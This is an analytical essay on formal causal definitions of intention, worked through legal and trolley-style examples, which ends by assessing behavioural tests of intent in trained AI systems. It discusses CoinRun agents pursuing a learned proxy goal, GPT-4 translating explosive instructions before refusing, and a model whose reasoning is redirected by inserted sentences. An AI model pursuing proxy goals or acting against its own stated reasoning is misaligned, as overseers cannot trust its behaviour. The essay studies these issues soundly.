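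| When we guarantee Henry's death | Grace's utility if she does nothing | At least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | no |
| if he uses the flask | 0.1 | no |
| if he drinks at breakfast | 0.9 | yes |
| in both circumstances | 1 | yes |

Only the breakfast circumstance is minimal. If Henry drinks from the flask and dies at work, Ward and colleagues' definition implies that Grace did not intend his death, even though she wanted him dead and the poison killed him as planned.

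The quota rule again explains the result, with each circumstance contributing the value of the harm multiplied by its probability. The result therefore also depends on the price of the poison. If the poison cost less than 0.1, reaching the surplus would take both circumstances, and Grace would intend the death in both. If it cost between 0.9 and 1, the flask circumstance would be enough by itself, and she would again intend the death in both.

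The circumstances need not affect how Henry dies. Suppose he always drinks at breakfast, but the model includes a variable for rain, which has probability 0.1. Grace then intends his death only on dry days. If we divide the dry days into nine equally likely kinds, any eight of the ten kinds of day form a minimal set, and she intends his death on rainy days too.

The same problem arises for the surgeon who might achieve either a full cure or ten more years. Guaranteeing the ten years where they would occur makes not operating worth 1.2, which is more than 0.7, while guaranteeing the cure makes it worth only 0.5. The definition therefore implies that the surgeon intends to give the patient ten more years but not to cure them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the opposite problem.

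### Unlikely harms in law

Ashton requires a definition of intention to allow an intended result to be unlikely, so that people can't attempt long-shot crimes with impunity. Ward and colleagues say their definition meets this requirement because an intended outcome "may occur with any non-zero probability".

That is true of the distant assassin. Suppose his shot has a 1% chance of hitting, the death is worth 1,000 units of utility to him, and the act of shooting lowers his utility by 1. Shooting then has an expected utility of 9. If the death were guaranteed in the cases where the shot would hit, not shooting would have an expected utility of 10. He would then do better by not shooting, so he intends to kill even though he is unlikely to succeed.

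But an outcome can be intended even if its probability is low. If Henry used the flask with probability 0.3 rather than 0.1, guaranteeing his death at breakfast would give Grace only 0.7 for doing nothing. She would then intend his death in both circumstances. Her aims and method are the same as before, so the only reason she does not intend his death when he uses the flask in the original case is that he was unlikely to use it.

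Assigning intentions to circumstances also complicates Ashton's requirement that intent not depend on success. If the assassin misses, there is no death in that circumstance for him to have intended. We can still convict him of an attempt if he intends the death in at least one circumstance he thinks possible. Ward and colleagues seem to reason this way when they say the robot surgeon intended to save the patient, even though the patient died. By that standard, Grace acted with the intention of killing Henry and did kill him, but she did not intend the death that occurred.

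### Judging each circumstance separately

We could ignore the probabilities and apply the test to the flask circumstance alone. Poisoning is worth 0.8 there, doing nothing is worth 0, and doing nothing with Henry's death guaranteed is worth 1. By this test, Grace therefore intends his death.

If the agent can observe the circumstance before acting, we can get this result just by choosing a suitable alternative. Ashton discusses *Holloway v. United States*, in which an alleged carjacker argued that he did not intend to kill because he would have killed only if the occupants refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, though other courts have sometimes accepted similar ones. Ashton also cites the legal scholar Child, who holds that the likelihood of the condition is irrelevant.

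Suppose the driver refuses with probability 0.1, in which case the carjacker kills him and takes the car. The car is worth 1 and the attempt costs 0.2, so this policy is worth 0.8. If the alternative is staying at home, the numbers are the same as in Grace's example. Guaranteeing the car when the driver surrenders makes staying at home worth 0.9, so the carjacker does not intend the killing. Another alternative is to demand the keys but walk away if the driver refuses, which is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Guaranteeing that the carjacker kills the driver and gets the car when the driver refuses raises this to 0.8, so he intends to kill in that circumstance. The definition therefore gives the court's verdict if the reference set includes walking away.

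Grace has no such alternative, because she can't see in advance what Henry will do. We could imitate one by fixing her *decision* to poison the coffee when he drinks at breakfast, which gives her 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Guaranteeing his death when he uses the flask brings this to 0.82. Neither change reaches 0.8 by itself, so she would also intend his death when he uses the flask.

Ward and colleagues don't expressly rule this out, since the decision is one of the variables in their model. Whether it works depends on how we read their minimality clause. If a smaller set of variables may qualify with a different choice of circumstances, then Henry's death at breakfast qualifies on its own, so the larger combination isn't minimal.

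Judging circumstances separately also gets some cases wrong that the original test gets right. Suppose a burglar spends 60 on tools to open a safe that is equally likely to contain 100 or 50. The burglary is worth 75 − 60 = 15 on average. He needs the prospect of the smaller sum too, since an even chance of 100 is worth only 50. The original test correctly implies that he intends to take the money in either case, because guaranteeing him either sum in the circumstance where the safe contains it would make staying at home worth at least 25, which is more than the burglary is worth. But if we consider only the circumstance in which the safe contains 50, the burglary loses 10. Staying at home is then better even without a guarantee, so judging that circumstance separately wrongly implies that he did not intend to take the 50 he stole.

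### Measuring influence instead

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, also assess behaviour one situation at a time, but without using the agent's utilities. For each state the agent was in, they calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of an event that any policy in a comparison set could achieve. The difference between them is the agent's *scope of agency*. The *intention-quotient* measures where the agent's own policy π falls in that range:

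$$\rho_\pi=\frac{P_\pi-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

A quotient near 1 is evidence that the agent acted intentionally towards the event, if the scope of agency is large enough. Grace raises the probability of Henry's death from 0 to 1, so the quotient and the scope of agency are both 1, regardless of when he drinks the coffee.

The distant assassin also has a quotient of 1 if he takes the best shot available, but his scope of agency is only 0.01. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say such a case provides too little evidence and look for more by analysing similar scenarios, which here might include some with a closer target. The method has a more serious problem with side effects. When Bob sets fire to his garage, he raises the probability that Alice's car burns from 0 to 1, so the method finds evidence that he intended to destroy the car.

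### Combining the two definitions

One repair keeps the agent's utilities and uses Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to find the variable, but replaces their best-value clause with a comparison in each circumstance. The agent would intend the variable's actual value whenever it prefers that value to the one the alternative would have produced.

Grace then intends Henry's death in both circumstances, the burglar intends to take either sum, and the surgeon intends both the full cure and the ten extra years. The surgeon does not intend the patient's death, because the patient would also have died without the operation. The recommender does not intend the sleeping user to watch, because the app would have recorded the same result whatever it showed.

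But the comparison sets no minimum for how good an outcome must be. If the operation gives the patient one more week, and the surgeon values that slightly more than immediate death, the surgeon counts as having intended the extra week. A lottery player who wins back half the price of the ticket counts as having intended to win that amount. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted to include "reasonably good" outcomes, but this would require a threshold that the agent's utilities don't supply.

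The repair also doesn't count Smith's death as intended when Jones doesn't mind shooting him and Black's backup plan would have worked. Smith would have died either way, so Jones has no preference between the two results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original definition does count the death as intended.

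## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Applying the guarantee test requires choosing variables, and two people who agree on every fact of a case can choose differently. Under the test, Jones intended Smith's death only if the model included a variable for the shooting, and the verdict on Grace's intentions changed when we added the weather to the model. The choice of variables can also determine whether someone who kills one person to save others counts as intending to kill.

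### The trolley loop

In the ordinary trolley problem, the man on the side track plays no part in saving the five people on the main track. In the *loop* variant, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, so the trolley would kill them by either route if nothing stopped it. The man's body will stop it, so a bystander who pulls the lever to save the five needs the trolley to hit him.

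Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first model this case with three variables: whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops before it reaches the five. The hit causes both his death and the stop. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever gives −1 and leaving it alone gives −5.

| Fixed as if the bystander had pulled the lever | His utility if he leaves it alone | At least −1? |
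|---|---|---|
| nothing | −5 | no |
| man dies | −6 | no |
| trolley hits man | −1 | yes |
| trolley stops | 0 | yes |
| man dies, trolley stops | −1 | yes |

The hit and the stop are each minimal sets, and no minimal set contains the death. The bystander therefore intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend to kill him.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then replace the hit and the death with a single variable that causes the trolley to stop. If we fix that variable and leave the lever alone, the man dies and the five live, which gives −1. The death is now a minimal set by itself, so the bystander intends it, even though the tracks, the man and the bystander's preferences are the same in both models.

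The first model clears the bystander because the death is a dead end, an outcome that affects his utility and nothing else. A harm like this can't belong to a minimal set if it is certain to follow from the chosen policy. Let $H$ be the harm, π the chosen policy and π̂ any alternative. For every set **Y** that contains $H$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{\mathbf{Y}_\pi}\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{(\mathbf{Y}\setminus\{H\})_\pi}\big].$$

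Fixing $H$ lowers the agent's utility wherever the harm would not have happened anyway, and makes no difference elsewhere. So if **Y** includes $H$ and qualifies, it still qualifies with $H$ removed, which means **Y** isn't minimal. A modeller can therefore clear many people who kill as a means by splitting the killing into the part they needed and the part they didn't.

### Results too close to separate

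Ethicists call this the *problem of closeness*. Philippa Foot raised it in 1967 with the example of a fat man who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while leading a group of cavers out. Rising water will drown the others unless they blast him out with dynamite. Foot thought the cavers could not seriously claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and not to kill him. But she saw it was hard to say how close two results must be for someone who intends one to count as intending the other.

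Suppose five people are behind the man stuck in the cave entrance, and his head is outside, so he would survive the flood. The numbers are the same as in the loop case. Blasting gives −1 and waiting gives −5. Guaranteeing only his death gives −6, because his corpse would still block the entrance. If the blast and the death have separate variables, the potholers intend to blow him to pieces but not to kill him.

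Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable is appropriate when the agent "cannot even imagine" the trolley hitting the man without killing him. This makes intention depend on what the agent can imagine. A bystander who has read about someone surviving being hit by a train would intend less than one who hasn't, even if both pull the lever for the same reason.

William FitzPatrick's answer, published in 2006, relies on the difference between causing something and constituting it. Being blown to pieces constitutes a man's death, whereas a fall might cause it, so an agent who intends to blow a man to pieces can't claim that his death was unintended. As a rule for choosing variables, this means merging two results when one constitutes the other and separating them when one causes the other. Causal modellers have their own reason to follow this rule, since fixing a variable makes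 sense only if it could vary independently of the rest, and no one could keep a man alive while blowing him to pieces.

Under this rule, the potholers intend the death and the bystander at the loop does not, because people sometimes survive being hit by a train. The rule separates the two cases clearly, but only because of a slim chance of survival. It also implies that a surgeon who takes a healthy man's heart to save a patient does not intend the man's death, because he dies a few minutes later, as a result of losing his heart.

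In Jonathan Bennett's example, which looks even harder, a bomber attacks civilians to break the enemy's morale. He needs them only to *seem* dead until the war is over, and he would be glad if they then got up unhurt. Suppose the enemy's surrender is worth 10 to him, the deaths −4 and the raid itself −1, so bombing is worth 5 and staying at base is worth 0. If we give the injuries, the deaths and the appearance of death separate variables, and only the injuries produce the appearance, then the deaths don't help cause the surrender and the bomber doesn't intend them.

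But that model leaves out an arrow from the deaths to the appearance of death, since civilians who died without any injury would look dead too. With this arrow added, guaranteeing only the deaths brings about the surrender and gives the bomber 10 − 4 = 6. The deaths are then a minimal set, so he intends them as a means. The causal facts settle this case however finely we divide the variables. They don't settle the potholers or the loop, because death alone would neither clear the entrance nor stop the trolley.

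Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 that a harmful act is harder to justify when the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm itself. The bystander at the loop meets this description under either model, since he intends the trolley to hit the man whether or not the hit and the death share a variable. Quinn's proposal therefore gives a moral rule that doesn't depend on solving the closeness problem.

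A court can't determine from it whether the bystander intended to kill. In murder cases, English courts can often avoid that question, because an intention to cause serious injury is enough and oblique intent covers deaths that are virtually certain. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, so the choice of variables could still matter if the victim was quite likely to survive.

Quinn also distinguishes between using a victim and removing one who is in the way. The others could have walked out of the cave if the fat man had never entered it, whereas the five would have died if nobody had been on the loop. The guarantee test can't detect this difference because the victim is present in every world it compares.

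### What people's judgements can settle

People's judgments about the loop don't help us choose between the two models of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by John Mikhail (2007) showing that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop than in the ordinary case. The same number of people die in both cases, so the number of deaths can't explain the difference. Intention might explain it, since the bystander uses the man only in the loop. But both models are consistent with that explanation, since one implies that he intends the trolley to hit the man and the other that he intends to kill him.

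In experiments published in 2015, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues varied who was on the main track. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that more participants judged pulling the lever permissible when more people were on the main track. They also report that when only one person was there, participants judged pulling the lever more permissible if that person was the bystander's brother than if it was a stranger. Pulling the lever in that case saves no lives on balance, so participants seem to have taken the bystander's own preferences into account.

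That supports one part of the guarantee test, but not its verdicts. In the ordinary trolley problem, the bystander does not intend the death on the side track, no matter how many people are on the main track or whether he is saving his brother. Since the judgements change but his intention doesn't, the changes can't be evidence that people attribute intentions as the test does.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then combined utility and intention in a theory of permissibility. It uses a *noisy-or*, a formula in which each factor has its own chance of producing a result. If either utility or intention can influence a judgement of permissibility, we can't infer from the judgement alone what people think the agent intended.

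To choose between the models of the loop, we would need to ask people separately whether the bystander intended to hit the man and whether he intended to kill him. It would also help to vary the man's chance of surviving the hit. If, as that chance fell, people became steadily more willing to say that the bystander intended the death, closeness would be a matter of degree. Two results either share a variable or don't, so no rule for merging variables could match those judgements exactly.

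### The student and her job

Dividing an outcome into parts can remove an intention that we expect to find, as it can with a killing, but it can also add one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this for a benefit, using an example suggested by Sander Beckers. A student can study for an exam, which lowers her utility by 1. If she studies, she gets good grades, which add 10, and the grades get her a job, which adds another 10. Her total utility is therefore 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't.

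| Fixed as if she had studied | Her utility if she doesn't study | At least 19? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no |
| job | 10 | no |
| good grades | 20 | yes |
| good grades, job | 20 | yes |

Fixing the grades also fixes whether the student gets the job, so the only minimal set contains just the grades. By this definition, the student intends to get good grades but not to get the job.

The arsonist's fire also led to something he wanted, yet he counted as intending both the fire and the insurance payment. To see why the student is different, let the means be worth $m$ in itself, the end $v$, and the action cost $c$. The surplus is $m+v-c$. Fixing the means gives $m+v$, which always reaches the surplus. Fixing only the end gives $v$, which reaches it when

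$$v\;\ge\;m+v-c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m\;\le\;c .$$

The value of the end cancels out, so the agent counts as intending the end only if the value of the means in itself is no greater than the disutility of the action. Bob meets this condition because the fire was a loss to him. The student values her grades at 10 and studying has a disutility of 1, so she does not count as intending to get the job, even if it is worth a million to her. If she cared nothing for grades, she would count as intending to get it.

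To solve this problem, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. The value of 10 has to move from the grades to this feeling, so that the feeling and the job are worth 10 each. Neither is enough alone, but guaranteeing both gives her 20, so they form a minimal set and she intends to get the job after all. She still intends to get the grades, since fixing them brings about both the feeling and the job.

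Adding a variable for the feeling isn't enough if the grades themselves keep too much of the value. If the grades keep a value of $r$ and the feeling is worth $10-r$, then guaranteeing the feeling and the job gives her $20-r$, which is at least 19 only if $r$ is at most 1. Under the definition, whether she intends to get the job therefore depends on whether she values good grades for themselves or for how they make her feel. Few people would ask about that before deciding whether she was studying to get a job.

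A modeller could avoid the question by always giving the value of a means its own variable. Whatever the student likes about good grades would then lead to nothing further, and she would always intend to get the job. But in the model where the hit and the death share a variable, the bystander would still intend the death, because it would still stop the trolley even if its badness had its own variable.

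Ashton's requirement about necessary steps works in the other direction. If the student aims at the job, she also intends to get the grades. But to apply it, we must already know that she aims at the job, which the guarantee test was supposed to establish.

### Worlds that could not occur

If we separate the grades from their value, we have to consider a student who feels she has accomplished something without getting good grades. Fixing variables often creates worlds like this, such as the one in the plane case where there is a payout without an explosion. Ashton asks whether a utility function that gives such a payout a value implicitly contains causal information.

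If the owner's utility function gives the money a value only after an explosion, it includes the fact that the insurer pays only after explosions. This is a worry because a causal influence model is supposed to keep facts separate from preferences.

One answer is that these worlds are usually strange but possible. An insurer might pay by mistake, and we can ask the owner what that would be worth to him.

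We might be able to infer the answer from his choices. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a result by Halpern and Piermont (2024) about agents who rank interventions, which are outside changes to the variables in a causal model. They give conditions under which such a ranking fits a set of beliefs about what causes what and a utility function over the variables' values. We could therefore infer his attitude to a payout without an explosion from how he ranked an offer to arrange one.

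This answer has limits. The owner might value a mistaken payout less because he would have to return it. We would then need another variable for whether he can keep the money, and the guarantee would have to cover that too. More seriously, some worlds really are impossible, so nobody could offer to arrange them. We dealt with this for the man in the cave by merging the blast and the death, but merging doesn't always help.

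### The climber

Suppose a climber values reaching a summit at 10, but only if she climbs there herself. The effort of the climb subtracts 3, so climbing is worth 7, and staying at home is worth 0. If we guarantee that she will end up at the summit whatever she does, perhaps by helicopter, staying at home is still worth 0. No set of outcomes qualifies as intended, so under the guarantee test she climbs without intending to reach the summit.

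Many goals are like this, such as winning a game fairly or keeping a promise in person. They also cause the test to miss an agent's other reasons for acting. Suppose a sponsor pays the climber a fee worth 1,000 for making the climb. Climbing is now worth 1,007, while staying at home with the fee guaranteed is worth only 1,000, so the test implies that she does not intend to earn the fee either.

Enjoying the action has the same effect. Suppose watering her plants is a pleasure worth 1 to Alice rather than an effort that costs 1, so that watering gives her 11. If the growth were guaranteed, not watering would give her only 10, so by the definition she no longer intends her plants to grow. If the pleasure has its own variable, guaranteeing both the growth and the pleasure would give her 11 without watering, so she intends both.

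We could likewise give the climber a variable for *having climbed to the top*, worth 10. Guaranteeing this while she stays at home gives her 10, which is more than 7, so it counts as intended. But this requires her to have climbed the mountain while staying at home. Climbing is part of having climbed, so the repair breaks the rule that two variables must be able to vary independently, the same rule that gave the right verdict on the potholers. Even with the repair, being at the top does not count as intended, because it is worth nothing to her unless she climbed.

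We get a better answer by asking whether she would climb if she could not reach the top. She would not, since the climb would then be worth −3. But this is the Counterfactual Test, which Kamm rejected because of the party example. Like the guests' indebtedness, the summit is worth nothing unless the agent acts. If we relied on this question alone, we would have to conclude that the host intends her guests to feel indebted.

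The two cases differ in that the host has a reason that passes the guarantee test, the fun, while the climber has none. We could therefore use the Counterfactual Test only when no set of outcomes passes the guarantee test. This combined rule gives the right answer in both cases, but it is unstable. Suppose the summit is still worth 10 if she climbs, and the sponsor's fee is worth 5.

| Cost of the climb | Value of climbing | Value of staying at home with the fee guaranteed | Would she climb without the summit? | Would she climb without the fee? | What she intends |
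|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 5 | no | yes | summit |
| 12 | 3 | 5 | no | no | fee |

At a cost of 9, guaranteeing the fee isn't enough to keep her at home, so we use the Counterfactual Test and find that she intends only to reach the summit. At a cost of 12, guaranteeing the fee is enough, so we skip the Counterfactual Test and conclude that she intends only to earn the fee. Yet at that cost she needs both reasons to make the climb.

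### Whose model counts

The choice of variables also depends on what the agent knows. Ward and colleagues draw two diagrams of a case in which Louis loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. Louis's own model has separate variables for the pedestrian and his uncle, but one variable is enough in the true model because they are the same person.

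The original story doesn't test this choice properly, because Louis fails an earlier condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an *action* as intended only if the agent had another option and no option had a higher expected utility. Louis fails this condition because he thought the pedestrian was very unlikely to be his uncle and would have preferred not to hit him. They treat another nervous man similarly, a climber in an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. The climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he had no other option at that moment, so he did not intend to let go.

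The choice of model matters if Louis drives into the pedestrian on purpose, mistaking him for a witness to his plans. Suppose the witness's death has a utility of 4 for Louis, his uncle's death has a utility of 10, and driving into somebody lowers his utility by 1. In his own model, the collision gives him 3, but he would get 4 by driving on if the pedestrian's death were guaranteed, so he intends to kill the pedestrian. He doesn't intend to kill his uncle, because as far as he knows the collision doesn't affect him. In the true model, the pedestrian's death gives him 14 and the collision 13, so he intends to kill his uncle. Only his own model gives the right answer, since he would be astonished to learn whom he had killed.

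We can therefore use the agent's beliefs to decide when one person needs two variables, but not in the loop case, where the bystander isn't mistaken about anything. He knows that the trolley will hit the man and that the hit will kill him, and we still have to decide whether the hit and the death are two outcomes or one.

When assessing blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes replace the agent's own beliefs with the beliefs the agent should have had. They would do this for a drunk driver who thinks an accident is unlikely, or a lazy doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it could kill a patient with a heart condition. The same substitution would be a mistake for intention. If Louis should have recognised his uncle's coat, using the beliefs he should have had would imply that he intended to kill his uncle, when he was only careless about whom he was killing.

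Using the agent's own model requires finding out what that model is. Compagno and Zennaro's *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (2026) avoids this by assuming that the agent knows the true causal structure. They identify an agent's goal by finding the variable its action responds to. For example, if people smoke for pleasure, changing how much pleasure smoking gives them should change how much they smoke, but preventing the damage to their lungs should not. Unlike Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, they don't assume that the agent is rational, so they allow for someone who smokes in order to damage their lungs.

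The guarantee test allows false beliefs but assumes that the agent chooses the option it believes is best. Compagno and Zennaro allow bad choices but not mistakes about what causes what. Suppose a man turns a dial to warm his room, not knowing that someone has disconnected it from the heater. If he values warmth at 10 and turning the dial at −1, the guarantee test applied to his own model implies that he intends to warm the room. Compagno and Zennaro require the action to be able to affect the goal, so he can't have that goal in the true model.

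They accept that they would have to drop their assumption for complicated or disputed systems, and they cite Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), *Intents in Actions*, on taking the agent's beliefs into account. Beliefs can also change. *Unintended Consequences* models an agent that acts on a wrong causal model and may abandon that model when it encounters evidence the model can't explain. If the room stays cold, the man may realise that the dial does nothing. Turning it again would no longer show an intention to warm the room, but the first turn still did, because intent depends on what he believed when he acted.

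## Testing the intentions of trained systems

The calculations so far took the agent's beliefs and utilities as given, but we can't observe these directly in a trained neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version of the guarantee test that relies only on behaviour. If the system changes its action when we guarantee an outcome, that outcome was one of its reasons for the original action.

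### Replacing utilities with observations

This behavioural test treats the system as a *policy oracle*, Γ, which returns a policy for any version of the environment. Let $M$ be the original environment and π the policy the system follows in it. A set of outcomes **Y** qualifies if fixing those outcomes as they would be under π changes the system's policy:

$$\Gamma(M_{\mathbf{Y}_\pi})\;\neq\;\Gamma(M)$$

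The system intends the outcomes in **Y** if guaranteeing all of them would change its policy, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. We can apply this test without knowing what the system wants, so it covers many systems. Under this test, even a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it leaves the heating off if the room is sure to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth and say that the test suits a system better the more it behaves like a rational agent.

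They state in Theorem 14 that the behavioural test and the utility definition agree under two assumptions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it maximises expected utility however we change the environment, and it must choose one policy over another only if the chosen policy gives strictly higher utility.

If the first assumption fails, the test can miss an intention or detect one that isn't there. It can miss the intention of a robot that waters plants by a fixed routine, because the robot may keep watering after we guarantee that the plants will grow. It can detect a false intention when an unfamiliar sensor reading confuses a robot, which may then stop watering for reasons unrelated to the plants.

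The second assumption concerns ties. If the robot loses nothing by watering, then guaranteeing growth makes watering and not watering equally good, and the test detects the intention only if the robot happens to stop. No system with a choice can meet this assumption if we take it literally, because once we fix everything the system cares about, all its policies are equally good, but it still has to follow one of them. The proof suggests a weaker reading, in which the system has a default policy and departs from it only to gain utility. That describes people who would rather rest than work, but a program may have no reason to stop what it is doing.

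Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem fails on the natural reading of the utility definition, which tests a set of outcomes against one alternative at a time. Daniel, the philanthropist from an earlier example, is a counterexample. He would switch to the other program if we guaranteed his schools, but not if we guaranteed only his clinics. The schools are therefore a minimal set and no minimal set contains the clinics, so by the behavioural test he intends to support only the schools. The utility definition can compare his program with doing nothing, so by that definition he intends to support the clinics too. The example involves no ties for the best option.

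The proof shows that guaranteeing an intended set changes the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that guaranteeing a smaller set would also change it, by making some other alternative attractive. The theorem holds if the reference set contains every policy and smaller sets must fail against all of them, as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version. The behavioural test therefore shares that version's problem with Daniel's clinics. It also has the problem with the broken fence, since the robot would switch to fetching logs if the fence were sure to be broken.

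Ward and colleagues admit that checking every minimal set is infeasible. This limits negative results much more than positive ones. If guaranteeing a single outcome changes the policy, that outcome is a minimal set, because the only smaller set is empty and guaranteeing no outcomes leaves the policy unchanged. But an outcome that doesn't change the policy by itself may still belong to a larger minimal set. With 20 other outcomes in the model, there are over a million larger sets to check.

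### The agent that ignored the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right. In experiments published in 2022, researchers trained agents on such levels by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with coins in varied positions went for the coin wherever it was.

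Ward and colleagues apply their test to both kinds of agent by placing the coin directly in front of each. The first kind still runs to the end, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second kind no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it did.

The first conclusion is probably right, but the test doesn't establish it. Suppose an agent values the coin and the end of the level at 10 each, and running reduces its payoff by 1. If the coin is guaranteed, running is worth 19 and staying put is worth 10, so this agent would also keep running. Ward and colleagues recognise the gap, and say the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Levels where the coin lies off the agent's path give better evidence, because an agent that valued the coin at 10 would make a short detour to collect it, and these agents did not.

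The second conclusion depends on what counts as a change of policy. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and a trained network follows one such rule. An agent whose policy is "go to the coin" goes to different places when the coin moves, but its policy stays the same. Moving the coin also doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it, since the agent still has to pick it up. The experiment gives good evidence that the agent pursues the coin, because the agent follows the coin when it moves, but this is a different test from the one in the definition.

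We could instead treat the whole training process as the policy oracle. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* takes a similar view of agents that look up an action for each situation without predicting what will follow. It suggests that we can call them intentional only together with the environment that trained them. If every CoinRun agent had received the coin's reward during training whatever it did, training would not have favored running to the end of the level. By this version of the test, the agent that later ignored the coin had run to the end of its training levels in order to get the coin. The same network therefore counts as intending to get the coin if we guarantee the coin during training, but not if we guarantee it afterwards.

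The same paper suggests a test based on disappointment for agents that also learn to estimate their future reward. In CoinRun, we would check whether that estimate drops when the agent reaches the end and finds no coin. This might reveal what the agent expected, but the part of the network that estimates reward could respond to the missing coin even if the part that chooses actions ignores coins.

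### Three conversations with GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They couldn't fix an outcome in the world, so they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the outcome had happened or would happen. If the reply then differed in meaning from the reply to the original prompt, they counted that as a change of policy.

In the first conversation, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user says that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin unless the user is allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

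In the second, GPT-4 is instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asks what to have for breakfast, it hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user has already suggested a banana, it just agrees.

In the third conversation, GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refuses to translate them when the user adds that they already know how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 translated the text with the intention of teaching the user to make explosives.

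An added sentence can change a reply in at least four ways, and the test is valid only for the first.

| Why the reply might change | Ambulance | Banana | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim is already met | help is coming | the user has said the word | the user knows how to make C-4 |
| The sentence gives useful information | the aspirin is the only question left | the user likes bananas | the user may not need a translation |
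| A different goal takes over | answering the question outweighs caution | giving breakfast advice replaces the game | avoiding harm outweighs being helpful |
| The situation looks different | the user seems to be in good hands | the user seems to know about the game | the text is recognisably about explosives |

Ward and colleagues give two readings of the third conversation. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. In that case, it didn't intend to teach anyone about explosives. Alternatively, it may have understood the text all along, and the user's mention of C-4 changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. They say the teaching may then have been intentional.

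On either reading, the test provides no evidence of intention. The guarantee test compares two options using one set of beliefs and utilities. If the added sentence changes the beliefs or the utilities, we are in effect comparing the choices of two different agents.

The direction of the change also suggests that something other than the guarantee caused it. Suppose a system understands the text, and values being helpful at 3 and the user's knowing how to make the explosive at −10. Translating is worth −7 and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses. If the user already has the knowledge, translating is still worth −7, but refusing is worth −10, so it translates. The guarantee should therefore make a system that dislikes the harm and has stable goals more willing to translate, but GPT-4 became less willing.

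As a control, the user could say, "I don't know how to make C-4." This names the explosive without guaranteeing the outcome, so if GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee could not be the explanation. Likewise, the heart attack patient could say that no ambulance is on the way.

The banana conversation already has a control of this kind. When the user suggests an apple, GPT-4 says that an apple is a good choice but keeps hinting at a yellow fruit. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did not intend the user to say "apple". The test doesn't strictly cover that outcome, because it fixes outcomes to the values they have under the chosen policy, and hinting at bananas doesn't make the user say "apple". But the example does show that GPT-4 doesn't stop hinting whenever the user names a fruit.

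In a further version, GPT-4 has to get the user to say "monkey" before "banana". It mentions a fruit that monkeys like and asks the user to guess it. Once the user says "monkey", it asks about the fruit again. Ward and colleagues say that GPT-4 adapts its policy after achieving its first goal, but moving to the next step of a plan isn't a change of plan. A proper test would have the user say "monkey" at the start and check whether GPT-4 skips the first step. The better evidence is GPT-4's written reasoning, where it writes that it needs the user to say "monkey" first.

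### How much a sentence can do

These problems would matter less if language models changed their behaviour only for good reasons. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how easily an added sentence can change what a model does. Their agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They interrupted its written reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, and made it choose a move.

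| Probability the model gave to the move it eventually made | How often it switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

The added sentence recommended a move, and it appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a user's message. A sentence that only guarantees an outcome might have less effect. For the behavioural test, the more useful result is that a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. If that rate held elsewhere and we tested ten irrelevant outcomes with one sentence each, we would have about a 64% chance of wrongly attributing at least one intention, assuming independent errors. So a single changed reply is weak evidence of intention, and we need to know how often the reply changes when we add a sentence that guarantees nothing.

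Where we put the guarantee matters too. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model assigned an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had made from the original prompt. So a guarantee in the prompt might have little effect on a model that continues from reasoning it has already written.

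Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. A robustly optimal agent that knew about the wall and wanted to reach the goal would not do this. If we inferred the model's aims from those moves, we would have to conclude that it wanted to stay where it was.

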